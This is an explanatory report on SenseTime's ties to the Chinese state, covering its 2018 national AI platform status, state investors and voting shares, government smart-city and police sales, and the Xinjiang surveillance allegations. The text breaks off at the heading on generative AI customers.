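# SenseTime and the Chinese state: its role in national AI policy, state investors, government contracts and US sanctions

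## What did SenseTime's designation as a national AI platform involve?

SenseTime is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that became known for face recognition. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded it in 2014 with Xu Li, its chief executive, and other researchers. It began in computer vision, software that identifies people, objects and scenes in images and video. It now earns most of its revenue from generative AI, which produces text and pictures. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since December 2021.

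In September 2018 China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) entrusted SenseTime with the "national open innovation platform" for intelligent vision. The status gives one company the job of building shared AI tools and resources in one field. Analysts and the press call the companies that hold it "AI champions" or members of a "national team". The designation shows that the government favours SenseTime, but not that it owns, controls or buys from the company. Its value to SenseTime is harder to establish, partly because much of the testimony comes from the company.

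### The 2017 plan and the first five companies

The platforms grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. Some Chinese AI technologies were to lead the world by 2025, and China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

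Companies do much of this work under a principle headed "Market-Dominant", which lets them choose which technologies to pursue and lead the development of standards for commercial products. The government remains responsible for planning, policy support, security, market regulation and ethical rules. Benjamin Larsen writes in DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) that China had traditionally reserved partnerships over strategic assets and sensitive information for state-owned enterprises, but planners turned to private firms because AI was advancing fastest outside those enterprises.

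The plan also provides for shared "innovation platforms" with open-source software, public data libraries and standard test datasets. One sentence extends these to the armed forces by calling for military and civilian users to share "all kinds of platforms". This is in line with military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and industry serve military needs and vice versa. The sentence does not name any company and predates SenseTime's designation by more than a year.

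The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) began assigning platforms in November 2017, giving autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. It added SenseTime on 20 September 2018. In its announcement, SenseTime listed the four earlier companies (naming Alibaba's cloud computing arm, not the whole group) and linked its new role to the development of the region around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. *SenseTime ramps up AI commercialization* (Ma, 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, called SenseTime the fifth member of the "national team".

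SenseTime was a newcomer compared with Alibaba and Tencent. It was four years old and had been valued at US$4.5 billion in its funding round that May, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's latest AI champion says technical standards needed for healthy development*. Its field, visual recognition, was an obvious choice for a platform because the 2017 plan lists speech and visual recognition as technologies in which China already led the world, and iFlytek had the speech platform.

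### The rules of August 2019

MOST published its rules for the platforms on 1 August 2019, more than ten months after it had picked SenseTime. The rules are therefore good evidence of what the ministry has expected of platform holders since then, but not of how it chose SenseTime or what it asked of the company in 2018. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English text in *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019).

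Leading AI companies run the platforms and may bring in universities and research institutes. A company applies to cover one narrow field, either directly or with a recommendation from its province's science department, and in principle each field gets one platform. The company must show technical strength and an ability to serve outside developers quickly. It must also commit money, staff and infrastructure for the long term, and set up an operating structure that others can review.

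MOST then convenes a panel that includes advisers to the national AI research programme, specialists in the applicant's field and people who run existing platforms. The rules therefore allow an incumbent such as SenseTime to help assess new applicants. The panel reads the application, hears from the company and assesses the logic of the proposal, the company's capabilities, the feasibility of the plan and the likely benefit to outside users. The ministry makes the final choice, taking into account the panel's opinion and its own overall plans for AI.

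A company that wins the status has to open a good deal to others:

- standard datasets for testing AI systems in its field;
- ready-made models, application software and middleware, the software that connects other programs;
- access to these through open interfaces, model libraries and bundles of algorithms;
- a place where small companies and individual developers can build and test products.

The company is the main funder of its open platform and may recover some of the cost by licensing its technology or charging for use. The guidance contains no promise of a ministry grant, but it directs provincial science departments to provide "relevant supportive policies", which could include many kinds of local help.

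The same provincial departments handle supervision. Each company writes an annual report, which the province examines before it goes to MOST. The rules do not require the report to be published. The ministry will close a platform if the company can no longer carry out its duties or if the platform "produces a negative effect on society". CSET's introduction to the translation says the ministry can shut any platform at any time and for any reason. The text does not go that far, though the second ground is vague enough to give the ministry wide discretion. The guidance lets MOST close the platform but gives it no shares in the company, no seat on its board and no veto over its business. The body of the document does not repeat the 2017 plan's sentence about military use.

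Later that August MOST named ten more companies, bringing the total to fifteen. Three of the new platforms were closely related to SenseTime's. *Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, lists them as vision computing for Yitu, image perception for Megvii and video perception for Hikvision. All three companies compete with SenseTime, and the boundary between "intelligent vision" and "image perception" is unclear. For about eleven months before the expansion, SenseTime had been the only company with a general computer vision platform.

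The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2022), in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, sees the expansion as a sign that Chinese planners were departing from their usual practice of backing two or three national champions. He notes that platform holders often report progress in fields assigned to other members, and that Alibaba kept competing in smart supply chains after MOST assigned that field to the online retailer JD.com. On this reading, the status recognised companies that were already strong and did little to protect them from competition with one another.

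### What the status conferred

The most specific account of SenseTime's privileges is in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report by the American analyst Gregory Allen, published by the Washington think tank CNAS. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met officials and company executives. SenseTime executives told him that the five champions had a privileged position in setting national technical standards, and that the status was meant to assure the companies that state-owned enterprises would not be sent in to compete with them.

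This account comes from interviews with executives whom Allen paraphrases but does not name, and who had an interest in presenting their company as secure and well connected. He quotes Xu Bing, a co-founder, who said in December 2018 that governments had historically kept nuclear and rocket technology away from private companies and that SenseTime was "very lucky" to be a private company in a comparable field. Allen also argues that the champions cooperate extensively with the security services in exchange for their position. He bases this on China's National Intelligence Law, which lets the government compel assistance. The law applies to Chinese technology companies generally, so it is not evidence of what SenseTime in particular gave in return for its platform.

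A privileged place in standard-setting would be valuable. Technical standards specify how an industry's products must perform or connect, and a company that helps write one can steer it towards methods it already uses. If the standard depends on the company's patents, competitors may have to pay to use them. Xu Li was asking for national standards within weeks of the designation. He told the South China Morning Post that face recognition suppliers had to meet each customer's separate requirements, and that common rules would let them compete on equal terms.

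A year later, on 27 November 2019, SenseTime announced that it would lead a working group to draft national standards for face recognition, whose members included Tencent, Xiaomi and Ant Financial. The group answered to a national standards committee affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the ministry for industrial policy. Ding Yi (2019), in *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards*, wrote for the business news outlet Caixin that the government had appointed SenseTime, while the South China Morning Post wrote that the company had been "elected". An election by other companies would be evidence more of SenseTime's standing in the industry than of state favour. Both reports rest on SenseTime's own statement, and Caixin could not reach the committee for comment.

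The appointment fits what the executives had told Allen, but it does not prove that platform status was the cause, since SenseTime was one of the largest face recognition companies in China and a natural candidate anyway. A white paper on biometrics that the China Electronics Standardization Institute (2019) published the same month suggests that platform status and standards work were only loosely linked. Its drafters included SenseTime and its competitor CloudWalk, which had no platform, but not Megvii or Yitu, which had just received theirs. Industry observers cited by Jeffrey Ding link CloudWalk's role in standards work to its funding, much of which came from government funds.

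Megvii and Yitu later joined SenseTime and Hikvision in drafting the first national standard on the security of face recognition data, according to Zhu and colleagues, so all four holders of vision platforms took part. The same researchers found that 18 of 38 Chinese policy documents on AI standards favoured a larger role for companies and markets. Companies got many of these roles because they were large and worked in the right field. Leading a working group also did not give a company power over the market. CSIS's *Coming into Focus* classes the planned face recognition rules as industry standards, which it notes do not have the force of law in China. SenseTime has also held a similar post outside the Chinese state. SenseTime (2020) reported that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, made it chair of a working group on augmented reality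 for mobile devices in November 2020.

The assurance about state-owned competitors has held up less well. MOST may never have meant to keep state enterprises out of SenseTime's field, and within a year, in 2019, it gave the related video perception platform to Hikvision, a camera maker whose controlling shareholder is a state-owned electronics group.

Larsen says that platform companies also gained access to public data and infrastructure. Baidu got test roads, Tencent medical data, iFlytek the courts and SenseTime surveillance systems. This access could be very valuable to SenseTime, since face recognition improves with the number and variety of images it learns from. But Larsen presents it as something that official support "implies", and identifies no agreement or dataset that SenseTime obtained through its platform. The 2019 guidance has no clause on such access either. Companies could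 also get this kind of data through government contracts. Jeffrey Ding cites a study by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who collected procurement contracts for 1,095 Chinese face recognition firms, only a handful of which can have held a platform. They found that access to government data did much to spur the firms' technical development.

### What the platform delivered

In return, SenseTime was supposed to give other developers useful tools, but there is little evidence that it did. Its best-known candidate was Parrots, a machine learning framework, which is a library of code that programmers use to build and train AI systems. Xu Bing told investors in November 2018 that 30 to 40 percent of the research team worked on Parrots and on computing infrastructure. Yet more than two years after Parrots was announced, none of the Chinese computer scientists Allen met outside SenseTime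 had heard of it.

That was only a few months after the designation, too early for a fair test of the platform. A February 2021 survey with 1,578 responses from students and researchers in computer vision, SenseTime's own field, provides better evidence. Jeffrey Ding reports that over 70 percent of employed respondents used PyTorch, a framework developed by Facebook, while only 6.5 percent had used any Chinese framework. Among students, fewer than 2 percent had used a Chinese framework. SenseTime's framework was therefore still not widely used two and a half years after the designation, though its models and datasets, which the survey did not cover, may have had more users.

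The closest match to what the guidance asks for came in February 2022. SenseTime (2022) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, launched OpenGVLab together with two universities. It offered free models that developers could adapt to four basic tasks:

- classifying images;
- detecting objects in them;
- dividing an image into its parts;
- estimating depth.

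The partners also published a benchmark for comparing vision models and began to release a collection of almost 70 million labelled images, starting with the part for image classification. MOST wants a platform to provide test data and shared models and to lower costs for small developers, but the announcement does not mention the national platform. It credits the datasets to the laboratory, which also hosted the site. OpenGVLab may have been SenseTime's way of meeting its duties, or a research partnership that would have happened anyway. The annual reports to MOST could show which, but under the rules only the company, the province and the ministry see them.

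Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that leading companies have commercial reasons to withhold what they are supposed to share. If they do, the platforms could turn their operators into government-endorsed monopolies. That risk looks smaller in computer vision than in other fields because four platform holders compete there.

### Shanghai, computing power and domestic chips

SenseTime's ties with Shanghai began before its designation as a national AI platform and continued afterwards. The company signed a cooperation agreement with the city's government in 2017, the year before MOST chose it. In July 2020 it started building a large AI computing centre in Lingang, a development zone on the edge of the city, and the centre began operating in January 2022. In September 2024 the centre became the first AI computing centre in the country to receive a "5A" rating. Shanghai's science and technology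 commission, STCSM, counted the rating among the city's achievements for that year.

Computing centres have since become the main way SenseTime serves national policy. The aim is self-reliance in chips. By Allen's account, in 2018 the company ran more than 15,000 graphics processors, the main chips used to train AI, when China had no major designer or manufacturer of advanced ones. US export controls have since made foreign chips harder to get. On 18 July 2026 SenseTime announced plans to work with fifteen domestic companies, including Huawei's Ascend chip business, Cambricon and Moore Threads, to build five computing clusters within two years. Each is to contain more than 10,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Caixin's *商汤计划年内发射首批算力卫星 拟建5个万卡以上国产集群* (2026). The company also plans to launch four computing satellites with a partner before the end of the year.

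If SenseTime builds all five, it will have more than three times as many Chinese chips as it had processors of any kind in 2018. For now they are targets the company announced at an industry forum. They show that SenseTime is aligning its business with Beijing's goals, as many Chinese technology companies are, but not that Beijing commissioned them. The chip makers in the scheme arguably matter more to self-reliance than SenseTime does.

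National policy no longer singles SenseTime out as it did in 2018. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the change. When the 2017 plan appeared, MOST led AI policy, and Chinese leaders understood AI largely through particular uses such as computer vision for surveillance. From 2020 the internet regulator overtook MOST as the most powerful body in AI policy, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the government worried mainly that China had fallen behind in generative AI. By 2025 official attention centred on DeepSeek, whose language models state enterprises and local governments were hurrying to adopt. The paper mentions SenseTime only in its account of 2020 to 2022, as one of three companies that dominated the world market for face recognition.

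Newer programmes also choose their participants differently. MIIT's 2025 call for AI projects in industry, *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, is a competition that any enterprise or public institution with legal status in China may enter, alone or in a consortium. Provinces and central state-owned groups nominate the projects. SenseTime can still do well under such rules. A government list of model industrial AI projects, *人工智能赋能新型工业化典型应用案例名单*, includes its cloud computing service for industrial AI models, alongside entries from Huawei, Alibaba and many state enterprises. Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology nominated SenseTime's entry.

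## How much of SenseTime does the Chinese state own, and does it control the company?

When SenseTime listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2021, investors with an identifiable Chinese government owner held about 6 percent of its shares and 2 percent of its votes. Including investors that are probably state-linked, the totals were about 10 percent of the shares and just over 3 percent of the votes. Neither total is close to enough to control the company. Its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, controlled it until he died in December 2023.

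### Shareholders before the listing

SenseTime raised about US$5.2 billion in twelve funding rounds between 2015 and 2021, and its largest outside investors were private companies and funds. The table shows the main holdings on 7 December 2021, from *History and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of SenseTime's prospectus. It also shows each holder's votes after the listing, calculated from the share numbers in that chapter. A holder's percentage of the votes differs from its percentage of the shares because each Class A share, which only the founders hold, carries ten votes, and each Class B share carries one.

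| Holder | Shares before the offering | Votes after the offering | Chinese government owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiao'ou, through his company Amind and funds it controls | 27.68% | 70.22% | None |
| SoftBank Vision Fund | 14.88% | 4.68% | None named |
| Alibaba, through Taobao China | 7.59% | 2.39% | None named |
| Primavera Capital | 3.08% | 0.97% | None named |
| Silver Lake | 3.05% | 0.96% | None named |
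| IDG Capital | 1.42% | 0.45% | None named |
| China Structural Reform Fund | 1.39% | 0.44% | SASAC |
| Shanghai International Group and a related company | 1.33% | 0.42% | Shanghai's state assets commission |
| Sailing Capital | 1.29% | 0.41% | None named |
| CDH Investments | 1.00% | 0.31% | None named |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 0.86% | 0.27% | Cyberspace Administration of China |

SASAC is the State Council commission that holds and supervises centrally owned state enterprises. Several of those enterprises own the China Structural Reform Fund. Shanghai has its own commission, which controls Shanghai International Group.

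Most of this state money came late, in August and September 2020. According to the share register in SenseTime's *Statutory and General Information*, the China Structural Reform Fund bought nearly two thirds of its stake that August, and the Shanghai group bought all of its shares in September. At the price of that round, the fund paid about US$100 million and the Shanghai group about US$150 million. Alibaba had bought its much larger holding in SenseTime's 2018 fundraising.

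Other buyers in 2020 included Guangdong Hengjian, a Suzhou Industrial Park venture fund, the venture arm of Shanghai Electric and a manufacturing fund called CDBC. Their names suggest state ownership, but the prospectus gives details only on investors holding at least 1 percent. AVCJ's *China AI player SenseTime files for Hong Kong IPO* supports this, reporting that state-backed financial institutions and local government investment platforms took part in the round that closed at the end of 2020.

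State-connected investors are common in private Chinese companies. Harvard Kennedy School cites research by the economists Chong-En Bai and Chang-Tai Hsieh, who found that private companies with such investors accounted for 33.5 percent of all registered capital in China in 2019, up from 14.1 percent in 2000.

### State money replaced other money after the US sanction

SenseTime first planned to list in mid-December 2021 with US$450 million from nine cornerstone investors, who commit before a share offering to buy a fixed amount and hold it for a set period. The US Treasury then sanctioned a SenseTime subsidiary on 10 December, which delayed the listing. Ten days later SenseTime published a revised list, also of nine investors, who had promised about US$512 million, according to *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors* (Lung and Li, 2021). The table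 compares the original list, from SenseTime's *Cornerstone Investors*, with the revised one, from its *Supplemental Prospectus* (2021).

| Investor | 7 December (US$ million) | 20 December (US$ million) | Government owner named by SenseTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund | 200 | 200 | Central government |
| Xuhui Capital | 0 | 150 | Xuhui district, Shanghai |
| Guosheng Overseas | 20 | 72.5 | Shanghai |
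| Guotai Junan Investments | 0 | 38 | None |
| SAIC Motor's Hong Kong arm | 30 | 30 | None |
| Shanghai AI Fund | 5 | 6 | Shanghai |
| Taizhou Culture & Tourism | 0 | 5.1 | City of Taizhou |
| HKSTP Venture Fund | 0 | 5 | Hong Kong statutory body |
| C-MER Eye Care | 0 | 5 | None |
| GF Fund, Pleiad, WT, Focustar and Hel Ved | 195 | 0 | None |
| **Total** | **450** | **511.6** | |

Investors with a named mainland government owner supplied half the money on the first list and 85 percent on the second, including US$209 million of the US$257 million in new commitments. SAIC Motor and the broker Guotai Junan are generally regarded as Shanghai state companies, and including them raises the state-linked share of the second list to 98 percent.

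Most of the replacement money came from Shanghai, not Beijing. The Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund is a national fund that the State Council approved and SASAC entrusted to the state-owned China Chengtong group. It had committed US$200 million before the sanction and did not increase that amount afterwards. The largest new investor, Xuhui Capital, was less than eight months old and belonged to the district where SenseTime has its Shanghai head office. City-owned Guosheng Overseas more than tripled its commitment. These investments are at least as consistent with a local government protecting an important local company as with a plan made in Beijing.

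Four of the five investors that dropped out were overseas funds, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime’s Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut* (2021). The fifth, GF Fund, is a large asset manager in Guangzhou. SenseTime may have badly needed the replacements, since institutional investors ordered only 1.5 times the stock available in the international part of the offering (Murdoch and Wu, 2021).

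The nine cornerstone investors bought more than two thirds of the shares on sale, but SenseTime was selling only about 4.5 percent of the company. Their combined stake was about 3.1 percent at the final price of HK$3.85, given in SenseTime's *Announcement of Offer Price and Allotment Results*. The Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund received 405 million shares, or 1.21 percent of the company, according to Law.asia. None of the nine received a board seat, and SenseTime stated that it had no side agreements with them. They had to keep their shares for six months.

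### From shares to votes

The state's total stake can be estimated by adding up the holdings of investors with an identified mainland government owner:

- China Structural Reform Fund: 441.5 million shares
- Shanghai International Group and its related company: 424.2 million
- China Internet Investment Fund: 271.7 million
- the five cornerstones with a named mainland government owner: 875.3 million

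Together they held 2,012.8 million of the 33,282.4 million shares in issue after the offering, or 6.05 percent. Central government bodies held 3.36 percentage points and Shanghai's city and district governments 2.66. The state's stake was therefore split among several owners with different interests, each holding less than 3 percent.

Each Class A share carries ten votes and each Class B share carries one, so the 7,528.8 million Class A shares and 25,753.6 million Class B shares carried 101,041 million votes in total. The state-linked investors had 1.99 percent of those votes. On a few reserved matters every share carries one vote, so the investors had 6.05 percent of the vote.

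A wider count adds Sailing Capital, SAIC Motor, Guotai Junan, Shenzhen Capital and the four likely state investors from 2020. It comes to 9.96 percent of the shares and 3.28 percent of the votes. Smaller financial holders, such as the investment bank CICC, could add one or two percentage points to the share total. These holdings would not have changed the result of a contested vote on ordinary business while Tang was alive, because he had 70.22 percent of the votes. All the Class B shares, including those of SoftBank and Alibaba, carried only about a quarter.

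Tang died on 15 December 2023. His 6.9 billion Class A shares immediately lost their extra votes under Hong Kong's listing rules, as SenseTime's *Cessation of the Weighted Voting Rights of the Class A Shares* explains. His widow, Yang Qiumei, inherited the shares in August 2024, when they became ordinary Class B shares. Biometric Update's *Wife of late SenseTime co-founder inherits 20% stake worth $1.6B* describes her as the company's largest shareholder and a managing director at the Hong Kong stock exchange.

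The change left SenseTime without a majority holder. The other founders' Class A shares carried 15.75 percent of the votes. Tang's holdings and those of the three remaining founders came to 36.35 percent in all, though nothing in the announcement commits them to vote together. If state-linked investors had all kept their 2021 holdings, the change would have raised their share of the votes from 2 percent to about 5.2 percent, or to 8.5 percent on the wider count. They had been free to sell since mid-2022, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of their current holdings.

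SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) still describes the company as "controlled through weighted voting rights". Hong Kong requires any company with weighted voting shares to use that label, so the label does not show that the remaining founders can win a vote on their own.

### The golden share claim

A golden share is a small state stake that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. Sources that say the China Internet Investment Fund holds one in SenseTime usually cite a November 2021 article in The Economist. The fund belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has held golden shares in other companies. Sayari (2026), a US company that sells corporate ownership data, traces a small stake in an Alibaba business to the fund.

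The fund held 271.7 million SenseTime shares from a series that the company began selling in April 2018. At the series price, those shares cost almost exactly US$50 million. Alibaba and Silver Lake bought shares of the same series.

The evidence for special rights is much weaker. Chinese company records do not label golden shares, so Sayari looks for clues such as a stake of about 1 percent or the sudden appointment of an officer with no previous link to the company. The fund's stake in SenseTime is small enough to fit, but many ordinary investors also held less than 1 percent. Before the listing, all the early investors had special rights, including the right to make SenseTime buy back their shares in some circumstances. Those rights and the agreement that granted them ended when the offering closed, and the fund's shares became Class B shares with one vote each.

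The prospectus chart shows SenseTime's main operating subsidiaries in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu as wholly owned, which suggests that the state holds no golden share in them. According to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*, the regulator originally introduced these "special management" shares in 2017 for online news providers, a group that does not include SenseTime.

The filings support only the claim that an arm of the internet regulator held a small stake on ordinary terms after the listing. An undisclosed arrangement remains possible, and the fund may have had more influence before December 2021 than afterwards.

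SenseTime named Tang and Amind as its controlling shareholders. The fund had 0.27 percent of the votes, so some online reference pages are wrong to call it SenseTime's "parent". A parent company controls its subsidiary, usually by owning most of its votes.

### Spin-offs

SenseTime has moved some of its businesses into separate companies that raise their own money, so state investors can now fund its technology without appearing among SenseTime's own shareholders. Its chip business, Sunrise, became a separate company in 2024 and had raised another 1 billion yuan by April 2026. Caproasia's *SenseTime IPO* (2026) lists investors including CICC Capital and Yuexiu Industrial Fund, whose names suggest links to state-owned groups, and private firms such as IDG Capital, but it does not give the size of their stakes.

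The healthcare business was raising money in November 2025 at a valuation of 3 billion yuan. SenseTime stopped counting its autonomous driving business as a subsidiary in August 2025, according to KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*. Investors in any of these companies gain a say in that company but no votes in SenseTime.

### Influence without shares

Chinese authorities can influence a company without owning it. The Communist Party can work through committees inside private firms. According to Harvard Kennedy School, a 2017 change wrote these committees into companies' articles of association and gave them oversight of strategic decisions. This evidence is about Chinese business in general and does not establish that a committee has directed any decision at SenseTime.

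State finance is more visible in SenseTime's listing, whose underwriters included arms of China's four largest state-owned commercial banks: ICBC, China Construction Bank, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China. But underwriters earn fees for selling shares, and several private and foreign banks did the same work. A state loan that SenseTime could not easily replace would give the lender more leverage than underwriting does.

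Regulation is the best documented channel of state influence over SenseTime. On 14 November 2021, five days before the company's hearing at the Hong Kong exchange, Beijing issued draft rules that would tighten scrutiny of overseas share sales that could expose data important to national security. Caixin's *How Will New Data Security Rules Reshape China’s Internet Industry?* (2021) reported that investors were watching SenseTime's sale to see how the rules would affect AI companies. SenseTime passed the hearing. Its lawyers believed it did not need approval from China's securities regulator, but the company warned investors that the authorities might interpret the rules differently.

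That uncertainty gives regulators leverage over SenseTime, as it does over other Chinese companies with sensitive data and foreign investors. The Cyberspace Administration, as the leading body in AI policy, can influence SenseTime far more through its rules than through its fund's votes.

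## How much does SenseTime sell to Chinese government bodies?

The closest published measure of SenseTime's sales to government is the revenue from its "smart city" business, which earned about 5.3 billion yuan, or 41 percent of the company's total, between 2018 and 2021. By 2023 its share had fallen below a tenth, and SenseTime merged it into a broader category. The company has since moved into generative AI, and its published revenue figures for that business do not separate government customers from private ones.

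### What cities and police bought

The main smart city product was SenseFoundry, software that analyses live video from a city's cameras. According to SenseTime's 2021 draft prospectus, cities used it to monitor public facilities, detect incidents and track the effects of natural disasters. Police were also customers, and they use face search to compare faces caught on camera with a database of known people. Pandaily's *SenseTime Shrinks Urban Security Unit, Increases Investment in Smart Cars* describes security systems for government as the smart city unit's main business.

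SenseTime sold most of this software to systems integrators, contractors that combine products and services from several suppliers into one package for a city. *Banned, But Not Broken* (Hawkins 2020), an article in The Wire China, quotes a SenseTime spokesperson saying that some government contracts came from state-owned companies specialising in smart cities. Xu Li told Bloomberg in September 2019 that police bought the technology through third parties. A search of government contracts for SenseTime's name would therefore miss many of its sales.

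### Smart city revenue from 2018 to 2023

The 2021 revenue in the table comes from EqualOcean's *China’s AI Giant SenseTime Posts 2021 Revenue of CNY 4.7 Bn*, and the other figures come from SenseTime's draft prospectus and later results. The amounts for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from SenseTime's published percentages, which are rounded.

| Year | Smart city revenue (million yuan) | Share of total revenue | Cities served at year end |
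|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 530 | 28.6% | 21 |
| 2019 | 1,271 | 41.9% | 47 |
| 2020 | 1,369 | 39.7% | 94 |
| 2021 | 2,140 | 45.5% | 140 |
| 2022 | about 1,100 | about 30% | 162 |
| 2023 | under 341 | under 10% | 163 (June) |

These figures are only a rough guide to sales to the Chinese state. They include cities outside China, which makes them too high, but they leave out any state-owned companies that bought through SenseTime's "smart business" segment, whose customers worked in fields such as transport, infrastructure and finance.

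The number of cities is a poor guide to current sales. SenseTime counted 162 cities at the end of 2022 and 163 six months later, but its smart city revenue fell by at least two thirds in 2023. The count probably includes cities that installed the software earlier and were buying little or nothing new.

SenseTime told investors in 2021 that it waited a long time to be paid because a "significant portion" of its revenue came from the public sector, but it gave no percentage. Its impairment losses on financial assets, which are mainly a provision for money it may never collect, rose from 61 million yuan in 2018 to 278 million in 2019 and 522 million in 2020, or 15 percent of that year's revenue. SenseTime did not say how much of the 2020 losses related to government projects, and the pandemic had also left some other customers short of cash.

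SenseTime described the later decline as a "strategic reduction" in its reliance on smart cities. Pandaily reported that the company had cut the unit's staff by more than 20 percent by September 2022, which supports this. Slow payment gave SenseTime a good reason to leave, but cities may also have been buying less. During the pandemic they had diverted money from its projects to disease control. In 2023 SenseTime collected 3.9 billion yuan from customers, more than its 3.4 billion yuan of revenue, so it was probably recovering debts from earlier years while making fewer new sales.

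### Xinjiang

SenseTime's most controversial police business was in Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. In November 2017 SenseTime set up a "smart policing" company, Tangli Technology, with Leon, a major supplier of surveillance and data analysis in the region. SenseTime held 51 percent of the company.

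SenseTime sold that stake to Leon in April 2019, according to a Financial Times report quoted in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). Fortune (2021) says the stake sold was 51 percent of Leon itself, but the Financial Times account is more detailed and names the joint venture. Leon said that Tangli would continue with its strategy and that its researchers had mastered the key technologies, so the venture's police work could continue without SenseTime.

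SenseTime also owned 49 percent of SenseNets, a joint venture with the video company NetPosa, until it sold the stake in 2018, citing "business considerations". Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, later found that SenseNets had left a database exposed online with location records for more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang. Hawkins reports that the records gave each person's ethnicity and that 28 percent of the people were Uyghurs. The database is strong evidence of what SenseNets was doing, but it does not establish that SenseTime built or used it.

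The same month that SenseTime left Tangli, Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs. He drew on police databases, procurement documents, companies' advertising and five people with direct knowledge of the systems. In the city of Sanmenxia, far from Xinjiang, one system ran 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghurs. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018.

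According to The China Project's summary, Mozur's article named SenseTime among five companies that had worked on the technology. The summary does not connect SenseTime to the Sanmenxia system or any other particular police project. The existence of these systems is well documented, but SenseTime's part in them remains an allegation. The US government later made similar accusations.

In 2020 SenseTime told Hawkins that its technology had "never been applied for any unethical practices". It denied doing business with security forces in Xinjiang and said its technology was not used there. In December 2021 it called the US accusations "unfounded", according to the South China Morning Post's *SenseTime postpones US$768 million IPO in Hong Kong*.

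SenseTime disclosed sales to customers in Xinjiang in its prospectus, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its technology was not used there. KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* reports that these sales peaked at 0.6 percent of revenue in 2019, which would be about 18 million yuan, and fell to zero in the first half of 2021. SenseTime said the sales had complied with Chinese law.

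SenseTime's denial about security forces could be true of its direct sales, since the customers may not have been police. The denial is much less persuasive if it is meant to cover Tangli, a policing company in which SenseTime held a majority stake. The 0.6 percent figure may also understate how much of SenseTime's software reached Xinjiang, since a contractor based elsewhere could have installed it there.

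### Did police contracts help companies innovate?

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether the data that face recognition firms get through police contracts helps them develop products for private customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts involving at least one of them among almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

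To measure innovation, the economists counted the software products each firm registered with MIIT. They trained a neural network to sort the products by type of intended customer, such as a city traffic authority or a chain of shops. The network was right about 72 percent of the time.

The researchers could not see what data the police had shared, so they counted the high-resolution surveillance cameras that local authorities had already bought. They called a police contract "data-rich" if it came from a place with more cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then compared how output changed at firms in the two groups after their first police contract. Since both groups had won police work, the comparison removes much of the effect of the money and prestige that any police contract brings.

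After adjusting for industry-wide trends, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products three years after a data-scarce contract than just before it, and about 7.7 more after a data-rich one. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2 percent of the firms' earlier output. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent.

Data could have this effect because a company can use it more than once. Street-camera video of people walking can train an algorithm to follow a face from one camera to the next, and the company can adapt that algorithm to track shoppers. Firms may also learn to handle very large datasets. They did release more software for storing and managing data after data-rich contracts, but controlling for their earlier experience with such software barely changed the main result. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the data or the algorithms trained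 on it had an important direct effect.

The result held when the researchers adjusted for the value of the contract, the tasks involved and the wealth of the area. It also held when they excluded contracts in Beijing and Shanghai, or in a firm's home province, where political connections might matter most. These checks make it likely that data had a real effect, though camera density is still an indirect measure of the data firms received. The number of registered products is also a poor guide to their quality or profitability.

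A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that police bought more face recognition technology after local unrest. Firms that won their first police contract in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6 percent, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. The 48.6 percent measures the change after winning a contract, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 20.2 percent, which is the difference between two kinds of police contract.

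Neither result can be applied to SenseTime alone, because both are averages across many firms, most of them much smaller and with far less private investment. SenseTime's use of contractors is another problem. A contract won by an integrator might not appear under SenseTime's name, and it is unclear how much police data would reach a supplier further down the chain.

According to Hawkins, Tang Xiao'ou presented figures at MIT in 2018 showing that the number of faces SenseTime studied had risen from 300,000 in 2015 to 200 million in 2017. Police contracts are one possible source of these faces, but SenseTime also supplied phone makers and photo apps.

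### Government customers for generative AI

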